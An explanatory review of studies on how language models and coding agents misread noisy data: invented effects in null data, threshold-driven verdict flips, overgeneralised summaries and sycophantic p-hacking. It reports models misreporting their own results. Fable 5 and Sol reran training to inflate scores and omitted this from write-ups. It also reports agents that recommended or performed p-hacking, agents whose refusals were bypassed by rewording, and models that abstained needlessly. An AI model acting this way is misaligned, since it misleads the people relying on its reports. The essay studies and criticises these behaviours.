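Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as a sign of bias, which is too strict. If 20 of 50 patients recover in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −19 to +19 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The scale also has no room below 0, so any variation in the ratings pushes the average up. Some of the medicines were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model could reasonably use prior evidence about them. But ratings were no lower for invented medicines, and nothing in the lists supports an average of 76.

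The researchers didn't test people for comparison or prompt the models to reason step by step. All three models date from 2024, so the ratings show little about what current models would do. But the task resembles a common situation in which a user pastes a few results into a chat and the assistant replies without calculating anything.

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a simpler task. They showed models five numbers, such as 2, 33, 9, 25 and 51, and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. For 100 random series, an answer counted as correct if it gave a rule that fitted the numbers or said they were random. OpenAI's o3 was correct 52% of the time, o4-mini 43%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%, GPT-4.1 8% and Llama 3.3 never. A proposed rule is easy to check against five numbers, so these failures are hard to excuse.

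The wording of the request explains much of this. "Explain the regularity" presupposes that there is one, just as "Why is the variant winning?" presupposes a real difference. When the prompt allowed that the numbers might be random, the average share of "random" answers rose from 12.8% to 75.8%.

### Identical answers with different labels

Code can prevent some of these errors. In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski made 2,000 survey responses about emotions, labelled them "UK", then copied them and labelled the copies "US". Microsoft's Copilot, on its default setting, described how the two countries differed in tone and intensity. Given five copies of a set of career ambitions, labelled by country, it reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, even though a keyword count had already given it identical results for every country.

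In *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, Frailey (2026) tested whether Copilot was relying on national stereotypes by replacing the country names with "country one", "country two" and so on. Copilot still found differences, and gave the numbered countries real flags. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a few short programs, counted the responses and correctly reported no differences. The Decoder repeated the career test in *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* and found a similar split. Copilot and Gemini Flash 3.5 invented differences on their default settings, while ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7 ran code and spotted the copies.

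Slower reasoning modes gave mixed results. In The Decoder's test, Copilot's more capable mode caught the duplication, but in Frailey's test of the responses about emotions, its "think deeper" mode did not.

Exact copies are an easy case, because a correct count gives a difference of zero. Real groups always differ a little. Frailey therefore had Claude write 1,000 different responses, assigned them to five countries at random and asked for a new analysis. This time Claude reported "real but moderate" differences between the countries.

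The countries' counts differed, but only by chance. If each country had 200 responses and 20% of all responses mentioned a given theme, the highest and lowest countries would typically differ by about 6.6 percentage points. After counting, the assistant has to compare the gap with the one random labels would produce, which it could do with the same tools by shuffling the labels a thousand times.

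### Missing a pattern that is there

One small exercise seems to point the other way. In a dataset made for an experiment on students, the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 invented people form a picture of a gorilla when plotted. In *Your AI can't see gorillas*, chi-raag (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to examine the data and describe what stood out. Both drew the scatter plot and reported averages for men and women. Claude also reported that people who walked more tended to have a lower body mass index. Neither mentioned the gorilla. When chi-raag uploaded the plot as an image, both described the pattern as artificial-looking, but neither identified the animal.

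chi-raag suggests that these models err in the opposite direction from people, who see faces in clouds. The exercise doesn't support much of that. The models missed the picture because they worked from summary statistics and did not look at their own plots, which is a different skill from judging whether a correlation is due to chance. They were also models of 2024, and he tried each of them on a single dataset.

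The models missed the gorilla and were also not cautious in interpreting the data. Claude suggested that people who take more steps tend to have lower body mass index values, although the data came from a drawing and described no real people. It began to question the data and its own conclusions only when chi-raag asked it to look closely at the plot.

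## Do language models explain results beyond what the data support?

Language models often add causes and conclusions that the data don't support, even when they describe the result correctly. In the tests on null data, a model had to decide whether an effect existed. More often, users give a model a result and ask what it means, as the product manager did with the checkout test. Some models also make the opposite mistake and refuse to draw any conclusion because a p-value is slightly above 0.05.

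### Explaining an unusual day

The app's jump in comments has a close parallel in research on phone data. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models explain 829 days on which an American college student was less active, slept less or felt worse than usual. The records came from three earlier studies that tracked students through their phones and regular surveys.

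A day counted as unusual if the measure was at least one standard deviation below the student's own recent average. With normally distributed noise, about one day in six is that low, so a student would have about 11 such days in a ten-week term even if nothing in their life had changed. Many of the 829 days probably needed no explanation.

Each model explained every day six times, once for each combination of three evidence sets and two prompts. The smallest evidence set covered activity, sleep and mood for that day and the previous two. A larger set added signals such as calls, conversations and phone use, and the largest also included context such as location or the academic calendar. The open prompt asked what may have caused the change. The bounded prompt also told the model to keep to the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference, and express uncertainty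 where the support was weak.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each of the 14,922 explanations. The overreach score is the share of questions answered "yes". The questions fall into five groups. The last column gives the share of "yes" answers under the open prompt across the three sets of students.

| Kind of overreach | Questions | Example | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
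| Cause | 3 | Treating two things that happened together as cause and effect | 30–39% |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting a guess as clear or established | 23–26% |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring a psychological state that nobody measured | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating a missing reading as a sign that nothing happened | 2–4% |
| Timing | 4 | Blaming a low reading on a later event | About 0% |

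The models usually described the low reading correctly and kept events in the right order. They then attributed the reading to a cause the data did not establish, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

The next table shows how many of the 16 questions got a "yes" for an average explanation. (A score of 3 out of 16 doesn't mean that three explanations in 16 overreached, because one explanation can overreach in several ways.)

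| Model | Open prompt | Bounded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9–1.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.2–2.7 | 2.0–2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3.2–3.4 | 1.3 |

The bounded prompt cut GPT-5-nano's overreach by about 60% but Qwen's by only 6–18%. It also reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence.

Giving the models more evidence didn't reliably help. Under the open prompt, GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the largest set of evidence than with the smallest, for all three groups of students, while Qwen overreached less. In the one study that recorded each student's own classes and deadlines, the average score across the models stayed the same. A model can attribute a bad night's sleep to a nearby deadline, but the timing alone doesn't show that the deadline caused it. An assistant with access to the app's release calendar could make the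 same mistake with a release.

With more evidence, Llama's score fell almost to zero for two of the three groups. The drop might reflect good judgement, but a reply that only listed the readings would also score zero, because the score doesn't measure whether an explanation is useful.

A hedged cause such as "may suggest stress" can still be scored as overreach if nothing in the record points to stress. That seems harsh when the open prompt was for possible causes, since a user may just want a list of things to check. The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because none of the 16 questions covers whether the explanation included ordinary day-to-day variation, which is probably the best explanation for many of these days.

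The exact scores also depend on who does the scoring. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations by hand and disagreed on 25 of them about whether there was any overreach. All three models were small, so the rates are weak evidence about the larger models behind most chat assistants.

### Just above the threshold

Besides the question about average survival times, which several models answered incorrectly, McShane and colleagues asked the same twelve models about a drug trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. One question was whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on Drug A, more likely to recover on Drug B, or equally likely on either, or whether this could not be determined. Another was which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe, with "no difference" as the third option. The researchers changed only the p-value and asked each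 version 100 times.

Their p-values included 0.049 and 0.051, which are practically the same evidence. With these recovery rates, a p-value near 0.05 implies about 300 patients per group. One extra recovery on Drug A would move the p-value from 0.051 to about 0.042. Yet many models changed their answers completely between 0.049 and 0.051. The table shows how often five of the models favoured Drug A, as a count out of 100.

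| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.101 | Advice, p = 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the prediction question, seven of the twelve models chose Drug A every time at 0.049 and at most four times at 0.051. They nearly always switched to "cannot be determined". On the advice question, the models that switched nearly always said there was no difference between the drugs.

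McShane and colleagues count Drug A as the correct prediction at every p-value. If every possible effect is equally likely beforehand, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. Someone who expects most drugs to differ very little would put the probability lower, just as the shop's past record lowered the new checkout page's chance of being better. Such a sceptic could reasonably answer "cannot be determined" at 0.051, but would also give that answer at 0.049, because the evidence is nearly the same.

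Saying "no difference" is harder to defend, because at a p-value of 0.051 the 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 16 percentage points in favour of Drug A. Telling a doctor that the drugs are equivalent would be badly misleading.

The most obvious error came on the survival question. Without the reminder that the answer options concerned only the people in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly picked the longer-lived group all 100 times when the p-value was 0.049. When it was 0.051, the model answered all 100 times that which group lived longer could not be determined, although the question gave both averages. That answer sounds cautious, and a test that rewarded abstention would mark it correct. The equivalent on day two of the checkout test would be telling the product manager that nobody can say which page has sold more so far.

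Dividing results into significant and non-significant also creates differences that people then try to explain. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane points out that a study with a p-value of 0.005 and a repeat with a p-value of 0.19 are entirely compatible. If both studies were the same size and favoured the same treatment, their results would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors. If tests of a redesign gave these p-values in France and Spain respectively, a manager might ask why it worked only in France. Before answering, an assistant should check whether the two countries' results differ by more than chance would produce.

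### Warnings about thresholds

McShane and colleagues expected good statistical advice in the prompt to help. They added either all six of the American Statistical Association's 2016 principles on p-values or just the third, which warns against basing conclusions or decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

Most models did no better, and some did worse. Claude 3 Haiku had predicted that Drug A was better every time at a p-value of 0.051, but with the six principles it never did. GPT-4o Mini fell from 99 to 10. With the third principle alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing Drug A even at a p-value of 0.01. The warning made these models more reluctant to conclude anything, though it was meant to make them rely less on the threshold.

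The researchers later tested o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering. With the third principle, it made 37 correct predictions out of 100 at a p-value of 0.051, up from 0 but still far below its 100 at 0.049. The researchers suggest that any mention of p-values may lead a model to give them more weight.

A different addition to the prompt worked much better. When the answer options on the survival question specified that they concerned only the people in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers at 0.051 rose from 0 to 100. This clarified what the model had to answer. Liu's sentence about the 5% level, which named a specific standard, also sharply reduced false positives in much newer agents. The tasks are very different, but both results suggest that precise instructions work better than general warnings about statistics.

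### Correct verdicts with faulty explanations

Models are fairly good at recognising a misreading when someone puts it to them directly. *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 preprint, reports that six models rejected most of 25 incorrect statements about statistical tests. They made more mistakes when given all 25 at once, and some made none when given the statements one at a time.

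But every statement was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The explanations are more informative. Models that correctly rejected a statement often made a new error when explaining why, such as placing too much confidence in an interval, relying on a threshold, or treating "no effect" as the default conclusion.

Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, found a similar gap using 26 misreadings from the guide by Greenland and colleagues. When the prompt explained the statistical context, three models rejected 97% of the statements on average, but only 85% of their explanations were fully correct. When the prompt only asked whether each statement was true or false, the figures fell to 73% and 54%. With the first prompt, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected all 26 statements, while GPT-4 missed one. But Llama's explanations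 were the least accurate of the three models', which suggests that its perfect score came partly from a tendency to reject statements.

Therefore, a product manager who asks whether 0.14 is the probability that the new page is useless will probably get the right answer, "no". The explanation of what 0.14 does mean is more likely to be wrong, and the manager will probably repeat that explanation to colleagues.

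### Summaries that broaden the claim

An assistant can also overstate a study's findings when summarising it. Suppose the report on the 24-patient pilot says, "Seven of the 12 treated patients recovered, compared with four of the 12 others." An assistant might turn this into "The treatment helps patients recover," which omits the numbers and replaces a past result with a general claim in the present tense. It might then add that doctors should consider the treatment, although the report made no recommendations.

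Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these three changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. For example, one paper reported that a procedure on the veins of patients with severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option", which turned a claim that surgeons could carry out the procedure into a claim that it worked. Researchers who run pilot trials often make the same change in their own papers.

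Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee define the overgeneralisation rate as the excess over the original 20, which gives 26–73% for the three worst models. Claude models stayed closest to the originals.

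Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them more likely to draw broad conclusions, and roughly doubled the odds across the study. The researchers compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Setting the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choices) to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

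They also compared three of the models with experts who summarise new research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Across summaries of 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without) were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The paper describes this odds ratio of 4.85 as nearly five times as likely, which is too strong when the outcome is common. Suppose 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.2, so 76% of the models' summaries would contain one, slightly less than twice the experts' share. The difference between the models and the experts is still large.

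The study measured how far summaries departed from the original text and did not check whether the broader claims were true. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" may be harmless when the evidence comes from several large trials. When it comes from a small pilot, the past tense and the number of patients are often the only signs of how little the pilot can show.

### Detecting spin

Models can help find misleading conclusions in other people's papers. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal, first showing it only the abstract's conclusions and later the whole abstract. Of these trials, 104 had missed their goal.

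The model correctly judged whether a trial was successful for 92% of the trials from the conclusions alone and 97% from the full abstract. It judged ten trials successful from their conclusions but not from their full abstracts. Six of these conclusions left out the main result, one emphasised an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed the main result with secondary ones without saying which was which. In the other two, the model had confused the new treatment with the standard one. Of ten randomly chosen trials that the model had correctly judged unsuccessful, only one had a conclusion with similar reporting problems.

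The researchers asked the model a factual question twice, without ever asking it to look for spin, and treated a change in the answer as a warning of spin. This method can only catch spin that misleads the model, and a human still has to check each case. But the method shows that a model misled by a conclusion can often correct its answer when it also has the results.

Without that second look, models may be easier to mislead than people. Koechli and colleagues cite a study by Yun and colleagues, which found that 22 models were more susceptible to spin than people.

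### Newer models and their own experiments

Many of these tests used models from 2024 or early 2025, and findings about language models go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, and that most no longer held, or had become much weaker, within 15 months of publication. The rates from McShane and colleagues and from Peters and Chin-Yee may therefore be too high for current models. However, Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in their study broadened claims more than the older ones.

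Recent models still differ in how they handle noise. In 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had several of them look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. It reports large differences among the models at every stage of the work, including how they interpreted noisy results. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better overall than the rest.

Fable 5 nevertheless misreported its own results in another experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, while Sol's achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention, after an adjustment for its slower training.

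Both models made their methods look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean even if the method does nothing, just as the best of 20 useless redesigns looks effective.

Both models' working notes show they recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

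The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear how little those methods contributed, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who had only the write-up could check every sentence and still believe the method worked. To find the problem, they would need to know how many runs the model had made and how it had chosen which ones to report.

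## What happens when the user wants a positive result?

Epoch AI got flattering results from its two models without asking for them. Many users do want a particular answer. A product manager whose team spent three months on a redesign hopes it wins, and one sentence in the request can reveal that hope. In data analysis, sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can affect which calculations an assistant runs as well as how it describes the results.

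### Meta's A/B testing agent

The agent that helps Meta's staff with their A/B tests has a safeguard against made-up numbers. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code computes every number it reports. In an early version, the model wrote its own Python code to fetch data, which was slow and often failed. It now mostly uses command-line tools that accept a fixed set of inputs and reject errors such as a date when the experiment wasn't running. The software also won't release a formal report if a section is empty or a table doesn't trace back to the output of an analysis tool.

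Daley and colleagues also improved the agent's answers by restricting it to material that experts in experimentation had vetted, because a large company's documentation is often outdated or contradictory.

The agent's developers had hoped it would automate decisions and think up new tests, but users mostly asked for their results. Smaller shares of requests were for data exports (8%), troubleshooting (7%) and answers to conceptual questions (5%). Most of the engineering went into checking whether a result can be trusted, which is the purpose of 52 of the agent's 97 written procedures.

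The agent still recommended p-hacking in a number of sessions, such as by suggesting that users remove the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it to look for any stretch of days with a significant result, and occasionally they got what they wanted. Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions this involved, so it could have been anywhere from rare to common.

Fixed code can't prevent a model or user from choosing which days to include based on their results. The code will still correctly compute the difference over the remaining days. Suppose a shop compares two identical pages for two weeks, with equal traffic each day. A single test at the end would wrongly declare the new page the winner 2.5% of the time. Dropping the new page's worst day before the test raises that to about 6%, and dropping its worst two days raises it to about 12%.

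Agents also make it easy to run extra comparisons. An analyst's time used to limit how many metrics, breakdowns and time windows a team could try, but an agent answers each request in seconds. If the two checkout pages sold equally well for all eleven weeks, there would still be a 24% chance that the new page won significantly in at least one week. Searching every seven-day period, instead of just the calendar weeks, would raise the chance further. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) warn in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers who use a language model to label their data can search in a similar way, by adjusting its instructions until the labels give the desired result.

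Meta now audits completed sessions for three practices: searching across metrics or time windows for significance, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending a running experiment because of its results. Under the audit, people may look at any data while debugging, but a launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began. On day two, the product manager could therefore split the checkout results by device to look for a broken button, but could not use an apparent gain on phones to justify launching the page.

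An audit of completed sessions comes after the user has read the advice, so it helps only if someone acts on the findings before the launch. Daley and colleagues report no audit results yet.

The safeguards also depend on the setting. When the team connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no report template to fill in or analysis to cite, its answers became noticeably less accurate. A product manager who pastes four numbers into an ordinary chat is in much the same position as a user of that forum.

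### Ordinary requests and requests with a preferred direction

The Meta sessions show that an agent in everyday use will help people p-hack, but not what leads it to do so. Experiments can test this by varying the request while keeping the data fixed. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues had two coding agents analyse data from four published papers under eight prompts, with ten sessions for each combination, or 640 in total.

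*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that ordinary requests and requests that favoured one direction shifted the agents' estimates only modestly. The agents refused direct requests to p-hack, but rewording the requests could overcome those refusals.

This is fairly reassuring about the product manager who only sounds hopeful. However, Asher and colleagues measured estimates, while a user who asks for an explanation mostly reads the conclusion.

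### The same estimates with a different verdict

In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5). Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. The neutral prompt only set the task. The belief prompt also told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

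| Prompt | Claude Code concluded "support" | Codex concluded "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. Under the confirmatory prompt, the share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent changed its methods, using ordinary linear regression in 22% of its models instead of 60%, but the new methods produced much the same estimates. It nevertheless went from mostly rejecting the hypothesis to nearly always supporting it.

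An assistant that did this with the checkout test would correctly report 54 buyers against 40 and a p-value of 0.14, then conclude that the new page is better, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code specified in 11 of its 20 plans what would count as support, such as significant negative estimates for at least four of six survey questions. It quoted such a rule in 10 of its conclusions. Under the confirmatory prompt, it specified a rule in 8 plans and quoted one in only 2 conclusions. In at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule, it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

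This can't be the whole explanation. Nine of the neutral plans also lacked a rule, and only two of those runs ended in support. Since 18 of the confirmatory runs ended in support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule did too. Alizadeh and colleagues identified three runs in which the agent loosened its standard of evidence. In one of them, the agent's main test wasn't significant, so it switched to counting how many estimates were in the expected direction. A written rule helps only if the agent applies it, or if someone else checks that it did.

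Codex barely changed its verdicts, so some agents may not have this weakness. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only two agents, on a single question.

### Opposed beliefs and a hundred models

In Alizadeh's experiment, a stated belief had no detectable effect on either agent's estimates. Miao and colleagues tested the same question and found a large effect. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, a short description of a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously using its best statistical judgement. They did not ask for a particular result.

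They tested four questions, each with 20 agents on either side. One was the immigration question, and the others were whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. In each of ten rounds, every agent fitted ten statistical models and read the results before choosing the next ten. It then reported one of the hundred models.

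On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. For immigration, agents with opposed beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the share of immigrants. Among 42 human teams with known views on immigration, the equivalent gap was 2.8 points. The agents differed far more than the humans in how conclusive their results looked, with an average gap between the two sides of 5.7 standard errors, compared with 0.6 for the humans.

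Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. Since the data contained no effect, this gap came entirely from the agents' choices.

In the logs, agents with opposed beliefs had nearly identical results after the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as each side tried different kinds of model, and the final choice of one model widened the gap further. In one pair of sessions, both agents found small negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent with anti-immigration views took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates, and adjusted for those differences.

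Either response could be reasonable, but an agent that looks for faults only in unwelcome results will end up with welcome results. The same could happen in the checkout test. The new page is 14 buyers ahead, and a hopeful product manager asks the assistant why it is winning. If the page were 14 buyers behind, the manager might instead ask the assistant to check for bots and logging errors.

Beliefs probably mattered so much here and so little in Alizadeh's experiment because Miao's agents had to fit a hundred models, read the results as they went and report just one. Alizadeh averaged across all the models that an agent ran, which leaves much less room for selection. The near-identical results after Miao's first round fit this explanation. The experiments also used different models, and Miao compared two opposed beliefs, while Alizadeh compared one belief with none. With 20 runs per prompt,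 Alizadeh could easily have missed a moderate effect on the verdicts.

### What reviewers can see

Most of the biased analyses looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of Miao's 160 analyses, and the results described above include only those 137. The reviewer read a summary of each reported model, covering the outcome, the sample, the adjustments and the statistical method, which is roughly what a published paper would give. Analyses from the two sides passed at similar rates. Three human reviewers with doctoral training in statistics or related fields looked at each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The human reviewers often disagreed, though, so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis was right.

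The reviewers couldn't see the other 99 models, and a reader of the final report is in the same position. Producing another report takes little time or money, since each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many plausible analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in the immigration study were among the most extreme 5%. That may reflect selective reporting, but the human teams may also have used methods that agents rarely choose. Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of human and agent models and found no exact match.

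An auditor who sees the whole session can catch more. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run by four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their political identity more closely. For each question, every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so that disagreements wouldn't come from answering different questions.

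Each agent received one of five instructions. The sceptical version described the hypothesis as implausible, the favourable version described it as plausible, and the neutral version did neither. The fourth asked the agent to look for support for the hypothesis while following conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. A separate AI auditor then read each full transcript and excluded analyses with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

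| Instruction | Excluded, all models | Excluded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% | 8% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% |
| Favourable | 22% | 3% |
| Seek support | 53% | 41% |
| Seek support, p-hacking encouraged | 57% | 48% |

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose 34 percentage points from the first instruction to the last for television news, and 66 points for programming. Most of the rise came from the two instructions to seek support. Calling a hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference.

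Excluding the faulty analyses narrowed the gap between results produced under different instructions but didn't close it. So auditing the transcript removes the cruder forms of p-hacking but leaves some selection that the auditor can't distinguish from reasonable judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an acceptable analysis 95% of the time when the request was neutral, but only about half the time when the request encouraged p-hacking.

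### Poor statistics or too much agreement?

An assistant that is bad at statistics should make much the same mistakes whatever the user hopes for, while one that agrees too readily should err in the direction the user prefers. Results from two experiments are consistent with agreeing too readily. In Miao's shuffled data, which contained no effect, agents with opposed beliefs made opposite errors. In Alizadeh's experiment, Claude Code's verdicts changed while the estimates stayed much the same. Better statistical training might not have helped much in either case, because the agents already knew how to write a decision rule and how to adjust for differences between countries, but used this knowledge selectively.

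But agents also overread data when nobody has expressed a preference. When Liu asked agents to forecast returns, they predicted far too many wins on null data under a neutral prompt, before he added the sentence about earlier research that pushed their answers up or down. Their standard of evidence was too low, and they did much better when he told them what standard to use.

Agents' analyses also vary a good deal without any pressure from the user. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data, and the agents differed widely in their choice of measures, such as trading volume in dollars or in shares. A user can exploit this variation even if the assistant never tries to please them. In Alizadeh's experiment, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its neutral runs. At that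 rate, a user repeating the neutral request would need ten runs on average to get a "support" verdict, which would cost about $17 at Miao's price of $1.68 per analysis.

Some of what looks like sycophancy is obedience. An agent told to select the results closest to a hypothesis is following instructions when it does so. It goes wrong if it then concludes that the data support the hypothesis without saying how it chose the evidence, because colleagues who read the conclusion never see the request. Prompts that only state a belief are a better test of sycophancy because they give the agent no instruction to obey. Their effects ranged from undetectable in Alizadeh's experiment to large in Miao's.

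Sycophancy rates from other subjects are a poor guide to how sycophantic assistants are about data such as conversion rates, because they vary widely even within one kind of advice. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

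In the checkout test, which of the two faults is the greater risk probably depends on what the product manager asks for. A manager who asks "Why is the variant winning?" assumes an effect but isn't asking the assistant to search for one, so the main risk is that the assistant accepts weak evidence. If the manager says that the launch meeting is on Friday and asks for the strongest case for the new page, the greater risk is that the assistant goes along with the manager. A stated threshold then gives less protection, because an agent can keep trying analyses until one passes. Colleagues at the meeting would need to know how many analyses the agent ran and how it had defined a win beforehand. An agent that keeps a log can report both. For example, it could tell them that the result on the slide was the best of 40 comparisons and that nobody had defined a win in advance.

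## When should an assistant decline, and what should it say instead?

The assistant can report the day-two numbers in full, whatever the product manager hopes for. Deciding whether to also judge the new page and explain its lead is harder. A cautious assistant would do neither until the test reached its planned sample. A more forthcoming one would always give its best estimate and say how sure it was. Or the assistant could let its answer depend on what the manager is about to do.

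### The case for waiting

Waiting for the planned sample is a simple rule, and its main strength is that it allows no exceptions. Every early result comes with some reason to make one, such as a launch meeting on Friday or an unusually large lead. An assistant that judges each reason on its merits will sometimes accept a bad one, much as Claude Code loosened its standard of evidence when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to support a hypothesis. Waiting also protects the 5% false positive rate of a fixed-sample test, which holds only if nobody acts on an unplanned look at the data.

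People also tend to remember an explanation longer than its caveats. By the time of the quarterly report, the manager may have forgotten that the data was early but will probably remember the claim that shorter forms sell more. The team may then shorten the forms on its other pages. If the final result shows no difference, the team will be harder to convince because it already believes the claim.

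But some data have no planned sample, and some decisions can't wait for one. Under the rule, a manager who is only curious gets the same answer as one who must choose a page tonight. And if the assistant says nothing, the manager still has the dashboard's estimate of a 35% lift, which is almost certainly far too high.

### The case for always giving an estimate

An assistant can correct that 35% only by offering a better number. Given the shop's record of past redesigns, the best estimate of the lift is about 1.5%. The new page has a 62% chance of being any better, a 4% chance of raising sales by 10% or more, and almost no chance of raising them by 35%. A manager who hears this will probably expect less from the redesign than one whose assistant declined to comment.

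The count of 54 buyers against 40 is weak evidence, but it still supports the new page. Someone who has to act is better off with a 62% chance of being right than with a coin toss. Estimates also change smoothly as data arrive, so an assistant that gives them has no reason to reverse its answer when a p-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051.

But the estimate depends on a prior. The 62% becomes 93% if you assume beforehand that every possible effect is equally likely, and an assistant with only four numbers has no record of this shop's past redesigns. It can say that most website redesigns change sales very little, but a figure like 62% based on that would look much more precise than it is.

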